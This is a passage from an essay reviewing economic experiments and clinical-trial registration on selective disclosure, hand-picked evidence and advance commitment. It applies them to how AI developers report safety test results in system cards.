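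Naive receivers aren't the only reason senders withhold information. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which senders still didn't disclose everything when a computer played the receiver, which ruled out naivety on the receiver's side.

Feedback helped observers discount silence a good deal more. In Jin and colleagues' sessions with feedback, guesses after silence fell by about 0.02 a round, or nearly a whole point over 45 rounds. That was more than twice as fast as in comparable sessions without feedback. Farina and Leccese report that older experiments found the same tendency, and that a study of the 1890s streetcar industry also found more disclosure as people learned.

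Readers of AI test results get very little feedback of this kind. Someone who guesses at a missing biology score usually never learns the real one, because the developer keeps it private and outsiders rarely run the same test. The sessions without feedback are therefore probably the better guide to how the public interprets a missing result in a system card.

### When only some results are missing

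A system card usually reports some things and omits others, which might make the omissions easier to notice. Farina and Leccese tested this by giving some senders one secret number and others two that they could disclose separately. A receiver who sees only one of two numbers has a strong hint that the sender chose to withhold the other.

Senders with two numbers disclosed more bad news. They reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% for senders with one number, and the overall disclosure rate rose from 57.2% to 65%. But receivers didn't become more sceptical. In both versions, their guesses about a hidden number stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers, so they hardly discounted undisclosed numbers.

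The senders' stated beliefs explain the difference. Those with two numbers disclosed more because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank, but receivers were not more suspicious.

For AI, this suggests that a standard list of expected results could lead developers to publish more even if most readers never noticed when results were missing. But the effect may not last, because developers watch the reaction to their releases closely, and one that left out a bad score and heard no complaints would have less reason to publish a bad score next time.

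### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

The best-known field studies concern food. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examines American salad dressings before and after a federal law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones didn't. Afterwards, the fattiest dressings lost market share. This suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing, since the new labels would then have given them no further reason to avoid the fattiest ones.

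This doesn't prove the shoppers were naive. Unlabelled dressings varied in fat content, so a shopper who judged them correctly *on average* would still have learned from the new labels which had the most fat. The stronger evidence against unraveling is that the makers of the less fatty unlabelled dressings hadn't labelled them voluntarily.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Farina and colleagues cite this study and Mathios's as evidence that sellers conceal more than the theory predicts. Jin and Leslie are better known for finding that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result didn't hold up with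 better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same fall. This challenge concerns the health benefits of grading, so it doesn't settle how diners interpret a missing card.

Field studies also have trouble ruling out other reasons for silence. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, show that when the audience has some information of its own, the weakest senders with good news gain the most from announcing it, so announcing it can make a sender look worse. A restaurant famous for its food might leave its hygiene card out of the window for this reason. In their model, senders may withhold good news when the standard is easy or when people already expect a lot of them, but they disclose fully when the standard is hard enough. A leading AI developer that leaves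 out an easy benchmark may therefore deserve no suspicion, but this excuse is much weaker if it leaves out a demanding safety test.

### The best grade out of fifty

Economists have studied hand-picking much less than silence. The experiment by Farina and colleagues covers both. Its participants were 414 students at Columbia University and NYU, and it used the grades from A to D described earlier.

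Each round began with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in it carried one of the four letters, and 45% of the balls in a red urn were As, compared with 10% in a yellow one (red corresponds to the good system in the earlier example). The sender saw the urn's colour and $N$ balls from it, and could show the receiver up to $K$ of them. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

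$K$ was 1 or 3, and $N$ was $K$, 10 or 50, making six combinations. Each student played 30 rounds of one combination, always in the same role and with a randomly chosen partner each time. After every round, both players saw the colour and all the balls that the sender could have shown. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

| Balls shown | Places filled | Belief too high by | Informativeness for a perfect reader | Actual informativeness |
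|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 of 1 | 66% | 7 points | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| up to 1 of 10 | 100% | 12 points | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| up to 1 of 50 | 100% | 10 points | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| up to 3 of 3 | 63% | 5 points | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| up to 3 of 10 | 95% | 5 points | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| up to 3 of 50 | 97% | 12 points | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The third column compares receivers' beliefs with the best reply to the senders in that treatment. The last two columns show informativeness, which is the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's belief. The first of these is for an ideal receiver who knew how those senders behaved, and the second is for the actual subjects.

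When senders had no extra grades to choose from, they left about a third of the places blank. With a larger pool, they hardly ever left any blank, because they nearly always had good grades to show. Of all senders, 56% followed the theory's strategy, which is to show their best grades, in at least four rounds out of five.

After seeing a single A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had only one ball, but at 64% when the sender had fifty. The first figure is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. The second is well above the theoretical 50%, so receivers corrected for selection, but not enough. Economists use the term *selection neglect* for failing to correct, or reading a hand-picked result as if it were random.

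### How far short the discount fell

The theoretical 50% is based on the assumption that every sender with an A among fifty balls shows it, whatever the colour of the urn. Some of the students wouldn't show it, so 50% isn't quite the right standard for these subjects.

Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". When the urn was red they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow they often showed their worst, although a better selection would have earned them more. Nobody could lie in this game, so their aversion wasn't to lying. Deception-averse senders made up 17% of senders in the treatment with three balls out of fifty, and 9% with three out of ten. In the three-out-of-fifty treatment, they earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the theory. The difference was worth about 17 cents a round at the experiment's exchange rate.

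Their restraint makes an A worth more. Suppose that 17% of senders refuse to show an A when the urn is yellow and everyone else shows one whenever they can. With fifty balls, practically every sender has an A, so

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{A}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.83} \approx 55\%$$

The paper gives no best reply for this exact case, but its regression for single balls also implies about 55%. The subjects were about 9 points too optimistic by that standard, and 14 by the theoretical benchmark. As the pool grew from one ball to fifty, they lowered their belief by 18 points when they should have lowered it by about 27. They therefore made two thirds of the proper correction, close to what Jin and colleagues' subjects made in response to silence.

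An average of 64% could mean that every reader discounted by about two thirds, or that about two thirds of readers discounted fully and the rest took the A at face value. Farina and colleagues show that a model with a fixed share of naive readers fits the overall pattern of mistakes. If the second explanation is right, a hand-picked report can fully convince a substantial minority even when readers as a group look fairly sceptical.

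Counting on deception aversion among AI developers would be rash. A student in this experiment decided alone and gave up a few cents, whereas at a company many people share the decision and a bad result can delay a product launch. Some employees may well refuse to mislead the public, but the 17% figure is weak evidence of how often they would prevail.

When readers discount too little, developers also have less incentive to commit. With perfect readers, a developer with a good system gains 11 points of belief by naming one test in advance instead of choosing from fifty. With readers like these students, the gain estimated from the regression is only about 3 points (66% against 63%). A developer with a bad system would get about 49% by naming a test in advance and 63% by choosing from fifty.

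### Whether silence or selection does more damage

Receivers misjudged missing and hand-picked evidence by similar amounts. When a sender with no larger pool to select from showed nothing, receivers' beliefs were about 10 points too high with one ball and 15 with three. When a sender filled every place from a larger pool, their beliefs were between 5 and 12 points too high. Receivers were most accurate with complete, unselected evidence, when their beliefs were 5 points too high with one ball and 3 points too low with three.

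But selection did more harm overall, because senders with a large pool selected almost all the time. In the treatment with three balls out of fifty, a perfect reader could have reached an informativeness of 0.39, but the receivers reached 0.15. Theory had predicted about 0.22, so the receivers learned less than predicted even though the senders were more informative than predicted.

Receivers got full feedback every round, seeing every ball the sender could have shown, but they were still too optimistic in the second half of the session. Feedback seems to have corrected this error less than it corrected receivers' misreading of silence in Jin and colleagues' game.

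Farina and colleagues also told the subjects $N$, the size of the pool, so that any mistakes couldn't come from wrong guesses about it. Readers of a system card rarely have that number, so they could be more credulous or more suspicious than the students, and the experiment can't show which is more common.

### When a hand-picked result hurts the reader

Failing to discount missing or hand-picked results matters more in some decisions than in others. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) tested a simplified version of a model by Di Tillio and colleagues in which a researcher wants an evaluator to approve a treatment.

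The treatment has a 50% chance of working at each of two sites. The researcher runs a trial at one site and must report the result. Before choosing the site, the researcher privately learns whether the treatment works at one of the two. If it does, the researcher runs the trial there. Otherwise, the researcher runs it at the other site.

A trial at a random site succeeds half the time, and after a success the evaluator should expect the treatment to work at 75% of sites. When the site is hand-picked, trials succeed three quarters of the time, and a success should lead the evaluator to expect only 67%. But a failure is more informative than one at a random site, because it proves that the treatment works at neither site.

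The evaluator gains the share of sites where the treatment works, minus a cost of approval. These are the expected gains at three levels of cost:

| Cost of approval | Random site | Chosen site, full discount | Chosen site, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0 | −0.025 |

An evaluator with a cost of 0.4 does better with the hand-picked trial than with a trial at a random site, even without discounting. At that cost, a treatment that works at only one site is still worth approving, and the hand-picked trial of it always succeeds, while a trial at a random site fails half the time. An evaluator with a cost of 0.7 should ignore the hand-picked trial. One who takes it at face value approves and loses on average, and so does worse than she would with no evidence.

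In the laboratory, researchers selected as the theory predicts, and evaluators didn't allow for it enough. Degan and colleagues nevertheless found that evaluators sometimes benefited from the selection. In the 2019 draft of their paper, evaluators gained if they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, and lost if they leaned against approval.

So hand-picked evidence is most dangerous to the readers with the highest standards, which would include a regulator that needs strong proof of safety before allowing a release. The danger also arises outside laboratory games. The same draft cites a study by Allcott of an energy-saving programme run by the company Opower, in which results from the ten sites that the company chose for its first trials greatly overstated the average effect at the next 101.

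### Why requiring "some" results does little

Many disclosure rules specify how much a sender must publish. Farina and colleagues consider a rule that requires every sender to fill all $K$ places. In the treatments with 10 or 50 balls, senders already filled at least 95% of the places, so the rule would change almost nothing. Similarly, if a law required AI developers to publish at least five safety results, a developer with fifty tests would publish the five it had already picked.

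Compulsory disclosure has more effect when senders have only one ball and so can't choose which result to show, but the benefit is still small. In a simulation of this case by Farina and colleagues, informativeness stayed at 0.32 if receivers read the results as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the compulsory results correctly on average. The gain from exposing bad grades is small because the rule also applies to senders who are averse to deception. A sender with a yellow urn and a lucky A might have kept quiet to avoid misleading anyone, but now has to show the A. The rule would help more if senders were less averse to deception.

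A rule could instead require more results. Farina and colleagues write that this always helps the receiver, and the data strongly support this for a pool of ten, where actual informativeness rose from 0.26 with one ball to 0.62 with three. But for a pool of fifty, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that three hand-picked results are better than one for real readers.

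The reason may be that three As, taken at face value, make a red urn 99% likely. But a sender with fifty balls from a yellow urn has at least three As to show 89% of the time, so if every sender shows their best balls, the correct figure is about 53%. A rule about how many results to show therefore needs to require a large share of the pool, and whoever enforces it has to know how big the pool is.

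The remaining option, and the closest to fixed disclosure, is to specify *which* results the sender must publish. The treatment with three balls out of three gives a rough idea of its effect, although senders there could still leave places blank. Subjects learned about as much from those senders as from senders who could choose three out of ten (0.59 against 0.62), and far more than from senders who could choose three out of fifty. Judging by these figures, naming the results in advance loses readers little information when the pool is small and helps them learn much more when it is large.

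Farina and colleagues also suggest requiring a summary, like the nutrition panel on packaged food. For AI, this might be the pass rate across all fifty tests. A single rate would leave out detail, and someone would need to verify that the developer counted every test.

Any rule that makes results public can also change how senders behave before they have results. When American states began publishing report cards on heart surgery, providers started to avoid high-risk patients, and sicker patients did worse overall. An AI developer could likewise skip the tests it expects to fail, unless the rule also requires it to run them.

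## Do observers believe a committed sender more?

If readers hardly discount hand-picked results, a developer has little reason to commit, unless committing makes readers believe the results more. Fréchette and colleagues tested whether it does in a laboratory experiment, using the model described earlier, in which the sender's announced rule produces the message with probability ρ. The subjects knew ρ, so the experiment shows how people use a promise when they know how likely it is to hold.

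### A promise with known odds

The subjects were 384 students at NYU, each of whom played 25 paid rounds with randomly changing partners. Every round began with a random draw from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. (Red corresponds to the good system in the earlier example, where one system in three is good.) The observer won \$2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender won \$2 whenever the observer guessed red. A round went like this:

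1. Before seeing the ball, the sender used two sliders to set how often each colour would lead to the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. The observer saw this rule.
2. The sender then saw the ball and could privately change the rule for that colour.
3. The announced rule produced the message with probability ρ. Otherwise the revised rule did.
4. The observer guessed the colour, knowing the announced rule but not the revision.

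Commitment power was 20%, 80% or 100%, and at 100% senders could not revise. Senders could send false messages in half of the treatments, and could only report the true colour or send no message in the other half. Each student took part in one of the six combinations and learned the full outcome after every round. The results below come from the last ten rounds.

### How far observers relied on the rule

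An observer can use the announced rule to work out what a message means when the rule is certain to apply. If it applies only a fifth of the time, the observer should give much more weight to what the sender would want to say after seeing the ball.

The students acting as observers generally relied more on the sender's announced rule when the sender had more commitment power. In the treatments that allowed false messages, observers who received the message "red" under full commitment were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red when the rule implied that a red ball was more likely than not. With commitment power of 20%, the difference was only 6 points. In the treatments where senders couldn't lie, observers had to interpret silence instead, and the differences were 56 points under full commitment and 14 points at 20%.

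Some senders announced almost complete honesty, with a rule that reported each colour truthfully at least 95% of the time. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”*, give the guesses of observers who faced such rules in the treatments that allowed false messages:

| | Rule applies 20% of the time | Rule always applies |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed red when the ball was red | 39% | 76% |
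| Guessed red when the ball was blue | 19% | 6% |
| Guessed correctly overall | 67% | 88% |

An observer who ignored every message and always guessed blue would also have been right 67% of the time. So a promise of honesty that was unlikely to hold helped observers no more than silence would have, but the same promise helped them a great deal when it was binding.

Observers still adjusted too little under both the binding rule and the weak one. With the binding rule, they could have been right at least 95% of the time by believing the message, but they missed about a quarter of the red balls. With the weak rule, they should hardly ever have guessed red. Senders who could revise under this rule reported "red" for 89% of red balls and 64% of blue ones. Even if the announced rule was completely honest, a sender would therefore report "red" for about 91% of red balls (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.89) and 51%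 of blue ones (0.8 × 0.64). Since there are twice as many blue balls, a ball reported as "red" had only about a 47% chance of being red.

These observers had advantages that readers of a system card lack. They knew ρ exactly, saw the rule in numbers, and had seen over fifteen rounds of feedback how often senders misled people. A reader of an AI developer's promise has to guess how likely the developer is to keep it, and may never find out whether it did. People outside the experiment are therefore probably worse than these students at telling strong promises from weak ones.

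### Checkable evidence mattered more than the promise

Fréchette and colleagues also measured how much information the senders revealed. The table shows the informativeness that theory predicts and what it would have been for an ideal observer who reasoned perfectly and knew how these senders behaved.

| | ρ = 20% | ρ = 80% | ρ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages can be false: theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
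| Messages can be false: ideal observer | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only withhold: theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only withhold: ideal observer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information. The rise was about two thirds of the predicted size, and the fall only about a quarter. The fall, from 0.85 to 0.77, is also less certain, because it is statistically significant in only some of the tests in the supplement.

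Real observers learned less than the ideal observer. Under full commitment, informativeness for real observers was 0.22 when senders could lie and 0.68 when they couldn't. When the evidence was equally strong, observers responded similarly to the message "red" from senders who could lie and to silence from senders who couldn't.

In theory, verifiable and unverifiable evidence should be equally informative under full commitment, at 0.50. In practice, a bound sender that could lie scored 0.34, far below the 0.90 of a nearly unbound sender that couldn't. Fréchette and colleagues take the gap between the two kinds of evidence under full commitment as a new reason to make information harder to misreport. For AI, that favours prioritising outsiders' ability to rerun tests over binding promises.

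An important limit of this comparison is that each sender in the game had exactly one result, so none of them could pick the best of fifty. Even if observers can check every score an AI developer publishes, the developer can still choose which scores to publish, and the experiment by Farina and colleagues showed how much information can be lost through such selection.

A rise in informativeness also doesn't mean that observers decide better, as the blunt test described earlier shows.

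### What senders did when they could go back on their word

The treatments with 80% commitment let us compare each sender's announced rule with their revised one. When lying was possible, the announced rules had an average informativeness of 0.43, and the revised ones 0.02. Most senders who drew a blue ball had promised to admit it fairly often, but many then reported "red". Observers were right to be suspicious of any promise the sender could revise.

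When senders could withhold the ball's color but not lie about it, letting them revise their announced plans made them more open, and informativeness rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Some had announced that they would stay silent about red balls so that silence would be weaker evidence of a blue ball, but once they held a red ball, they preferred to show it.

The warning that commitment can leave observers less informed rests on this manoeuvre, but relatively few students used it fully. Fréchette and colleagues sorted the strategies in this treatment into four groups. Only 23% closely matched the theory, including in how much to hide. In another 22%, students revised but had hidden little to begin with. The theoretical harm from letting senders bind themselves to silence is therefore real, but it was small here, mainly because most senders didn't exploit the opportunity.

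### Commitment-blind senders

About a third of the strategies showed what Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*, in which the sender announces the same rule it would follow if it couldn't commit.

When lying was possible, some senders announced that they would say "red" whatever the ball was. A sender who has just drawn a blue ball would like to say "red", but if the sender announces this as a rule in advance, the observer can tell that the message is worthless. These strategies made up 30% of all strategies in the treatment with 80% commitment and had an informativeness of 0.01. Under full commitment, such a sender earns the lowest payoff available, and could have got observers to guess "red" more often by promising to admit some blue balls.

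When senders could only withhold information, the same habit had the opposite effect. Commitment-blind senders, who accounted for 33% of strategies, announced that they would reveal red balls and stay silent about blue ones, so observers could tell the colours apart almost perfectly (informativeness was 0.94). These senders could have done better by hiding some red balls, as the theory recommends.

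One mistake thus explains why senders revealed too little in one setting and too much in the other. A dislike of lying can't explain both, because it would make senders more informative when false messages are possible. Observers' errors don't explain much either. If senders had responded optimally to the observers they faced, the gap between the two settings under full commitment would have been 35% as large. A model that includes the senders' different styles and random mistakes by both senders and observers reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap.

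Fréchette and colleagues can't say why some senders behaved like this. The students may have misunderstood what commitment was for, misjudged how observers would react, or copied into the first stage what they planned for the second. Choosing a whole rule is also harder than choosing one message. They cite an experiment by Nguyen in which senders picked from a short menu of ready-made rules, and a large fraction chose well given how observers behaved. This suggests that the difficulty of the task causes some of the commitment blindness, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

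An AI company has more time and better advice than a student with a slider, but could make a similar mistake. Suppose the company reserves the right in its publication policy to drop any result it dislikes. It will be glad to have that right on launch day, but once it announces the policy, readers know to expect only good results, and the company gives up the extra belief a stricter policy might have earned.

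### Sceptics, believers and the word "red"

Individual observers differed widely from the averages. Fréchette and colleagues looked at these differences most closely in a simpler version of the game with 70 students, full commitment and only two messages. An ideal observer would always guess red when the message made a red ball more likely than not, and never otherwise. Real observers guessed red 57% of the time when they should have and 11% of the time when they shouldn't have.

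Nearly nine in ten observers behaved, in more than 80% of their guesses, as if they guessed red whenever the evidence exceeded a personal threshold. But only a quarter had a threshold within 5 points of the ideal observer's. Some of the others required too much evidence before guessing red, and some required too little. In the original game with 20% commitment and false messages allowed, all the observers who departed from the ideal were too trusting.

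Observers were also swayed by the literal meaning of a message, even though they could see the exact rule behind it. A sender could set the sliders so that the message "blue" pointed to a red ball. When the evidence favoured red, observers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% of the time if it was "blue". When the evidence was against red, the figures were 21% and 5%. Similarly, a developer that reports its model "passed" may well get some credit for the word, even from readers who could look up how easy the test was.

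Scepticism is useful because senders who notice it have to offer better evidence. The blunt test, reporting half of the blue balls as "red", often fails to persuade real observers. Given how these students guessed, a fully committed sender who could lie would have done best by reporting only about 37% of the blue balls as red, which would leave observers about 57% sure that a ball reported as red was red. A sender who could only withhold would have done best by hiding about 21% of the blue balls. These shares follow from the informativeness of the senders' best replies, which Fréchette and colleagues put at 0.60 and 0.75 respectively. Payoffs differed little around these points, so senders had only a weak incentive to get them exactly right.

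Another treatment, with 72 students, tested whether observers get better evidence by being harder to persuade. A correct guess of red now paid 67 cents instead of \$2, so observers needed to be 75% sure before guessing red. In theory, a fully committed sender should respond by cutting the share of blue balls it reports as "red" from a half to a sixth.

Senders did become more informative. On average, an ideal observer would have believed more strongly in a red ball when the ball was red than when it was blue, by 30 points in the standard game and 42 with the stricter observers. Theory predicted a rise from 25 to 63, so the students made about a third of the predicted change. A sizeable minority kept using rules that would have suited the standard game but couldn't persuade the stricter observers.

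This supports the earlier suggestion that a regulator can improve the tests it is offered by announcing a demanding standard. The support is limited because the experiment's payment scheme made these observers strict. They had no reason to relax after seeing a message, whereas a regulator might have one.

### Do readers trust preregistered research more?

In the laboratory, a computer enforced the commitment. Scientists who preregister a study make a weaker commitment, because they can still deviate from the plan they filed.

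In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tested whether preregistration or familiarity with the researcher affected how much 209 active academics trusted reported outcomes. The team expected preregistration to increase trust but found no strong evidence either way.

Field and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 20 would mean that the data were 20 times as likely if preregistration raises trust as if it doesn't, and one of 1/20 would mean the reverse. Their results were ambiguous, so the study leaves open whether preregistration has a modest effect on trust or none.

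Researchers give a more favourable answer when asked directly. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* reports that Alister and colleagues found researchers said they would be more confident that a finding would replicate if the study had followed open-science practices such as preregistration. But it is easier to say that a practice would matter than to let it change how one reads a particular result, and respondents may know which answer sounds responsible. The question also covered open-science practices generally, so the extra confidence can't all be credited to preregistration.

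In interviews reported in *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research*, scientists who had preregistered their own work named greater public trust in animal research among the advantages. The interviews show what senders hope for, but nobody measured whether the public trusted them more.

In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, students would have rewarded a sender only slightly for naming a test in advance, which is consistent with a small effect on trust. If academics read journals in the same way, only a very precise experiment could detect the effect.

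Academics might also have better reasons for not trusting a study more when its authors commit to a plan. They may doubt that authors follow their plans, in which case the promise is like a rule with low ρ. Or they may think they can already learn most of what they need to know from other features of the study, such as its sample size or its authors' record. The ambiguous result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

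A protocol like PREP-Eval relies on readers' reactions to discourage developers from changing their plans. If even academics don't clearly reward preregistration, a developer can't count on the public to do so.

### Whether the extra trust would be deserved

Readers who give preregistered work no extra credit may be right. The credit it deserves depends on how much preregistration reduces false positives, and any reduction should be visible in the results.

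Suppose half of all hypotheses are true and a study detects a true effect 80% of the time. If researchers stick to one planned analysis, they might report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. Then 42.5% of studies are positive, and a positive result is 94% likely to be right. If researchers can try several analyses and report the best, the false-positive rate might rise to 30%. Then 55% of studies are positive, and a positive result is 73% likely to be right. Preregistration that works as intended should therefore lower the share of positive results and make each one more believable.

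In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have a lower proportion of positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences.

That weakens the case for trusting a result just because it was preregistered, but it doesn't show that preregistration is useless. Researchers may choose to preregister only the hypotheses they are already confident about. In the example, if 70% of the preregistered hypotheses were true, 57.5% of the studies testing them would be positive even with a false-positive rate of 5%, and each positive result would be about 97% likely to be right. Two groups of studies can therefore have equal shares of positive results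 but differ greatly in reliability. A better test would compare how often each group's findings hold up in new studies.

Some critics worry that readers will believe preregistered findings too much. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that journals' preregistration badges create false confidence, partly because journals award them to papers with undisclosed departures from their plans. It mentions colleagues who call badges "a quick and easy sign that I can trust this study more". These are anecdotes, whereas Field and colleagues tested for greater trust and did not find clear evidence of it. Both could be accurate if a few readers treat the badge as a guarantee and most ignore it.

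The article's other point is that a plan made in advance, even when followed perfectly, stops researchers from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards but doesn't correct for an unlucky sample or a poor measurement. Similarly, if an AI developer names one benchmark beforehand and runs it once, readers can rule out selection, but they still need to know how much the score would vary on a second run and whether the benchmark measures the danger they care about.

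## Are such commitments kept? The record of clinical trials

Medicine has the longest record of making researchers name their measures in advance and publish what they find. These requirements arose partly because companies had hidden bad results. SmithKline Beecham, for example, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine didn't help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an article from the magazine Undark reprinted by the Good Men Project.

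A clinical trial usually has one or two *primary outcomes*, the main measures by which researchers will judge the treatment, and a dozen or so secondary ones. Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because, with so many measures, a useless drug could easily look good on at least one by luck. Suppose such a drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on each measure. If researchers can pick the best of thirteen independent measures afterwards, the chance of a false success rises to $1-0.975^{13}$, or 28%.

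### The journal editors' rule and the 2007 law

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The entry is dated and lists the outcomes the trial will measure, so readers can check whether the paper reports the same ones. But the rule doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so researchers who dislike their results can choose not to write the paper.

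The US Congress closed part of that gap with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Act covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices if the trial has some connection to the United States, except for the earliest (Phase 1) drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor (the company, university or other organisation responsible for the trial) must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and generally has to submit results within a year of the trial's primary completion date.

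Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists what the results must contain: how many people took part at each stage, who they were, how they did on the primary and secondary outcomes, any appropriate statistical tests, and adverse events. The law doesn't regulate trial design, so sponsors still choose what to measure.

A sponsor that doesn't comply risks fines of \$10,000 a day and the loss of government grants. The FDA first sends a warning called a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, the FDA can send a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and it can impose a fine if the sponsor still hasn't acted after 30 days. The detailed rules that made these penalties enforceable took effect only in January 2017.

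Most trials fall outside the US law. In October 2020, thirty leading UK universities had 1,468 trials that had ended more than a year earlier and still had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, only four of these trials were subject to the law. The true number was probably higher, because a federal court had ruled that February that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017.

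### Positive results before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from picking their best outcome, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this decline in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of them.

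| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present one of those as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. I find this more persuasive than the drop itself because it shows how much selective reporting could have changed the later results.

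Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. A shift from placebos to effective treatments as the comparison for new drugs is unlikely to have caused it, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Journals' preference for positive findings is also an unlikely cause, since researchers published nearly all trials of this size.

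A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop either. The paper's tables show that roughly half of the early trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing any illness, compared with only four of the later trials. Among trials that measured deaths or illness, the share showing a benefit still fell from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

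Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the early ones. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, it is impossible to separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't show registration caused the trend.

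A trial counted as "registered before publication" may have been registered after it began. This was probably true of twelve of the 25 later trials, which were first funded before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from changing the primary outcome at the end.

Null results can become more common without any new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in leading journals, all from 2010 or later. Between 2010–2015 and 2021–2025, the share with a non-significant primary outcome rose from 60% to 75%, and the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period has only five trials, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows why simply comparing null results before and after a rule can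 mislead.

Registration probably did reduce the number of positive heart trials. How much of the fall from 57% to 8% it explains is unknown.

### When the journal commits as well

Psychology journals have tried a stronger arrangement called a *registered report*. Researchers submit their question and methods, reviewers assess them, and the journal decides before anyone knows the results whether it will publish the study.

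*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Suppose that both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses and that the true success rate is 44%. Out of 100 studies, 44 would succeed and 56 would fail. For successes to make up 96% of published results, journals would have to publish all 44 successes and only about two of the failures, or researchers would have to turn many failures into successes by reanalysing the data.

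The two groups probably weren't that similar. Researchers may choose registered reports to test risky ideas or to retest famous findings they doubt, and either would lower the success rate. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference.

Van den Akker and colleagues, however, found no drop in positive results when researchers only preregistered their plans. Those researchers still had to get a finished paper accepted by a journal, and a positive finding made that easier. In a registered report, the journal accepts the paper before the results are known, so the researcher gains much less from a flattering result. Reviewers can also reject a weak test before anyone runs it, which partly answers the worry that senders will commit to tests that reveal little.

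### Entries that are vague or late

A vague registration is easy to keep because it rules out little. One hepatitis C trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) had registered a measure of the virus in patients' blood "up to 8 weeks" into treatment. The paper gave results for weeks 2 and 4. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) counted the outcome as missing because there was no figure for week 8. A defender of the paper could reply that weeks 2 and 4 are both "up to 8 weeks", which would not have been possible if the registration had named week 8.

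Researchers can also commit to different outcomes in different places. For one trial published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol (the full plan of the trial). This gave the researchers a good chance of matching one set whatever they reported.

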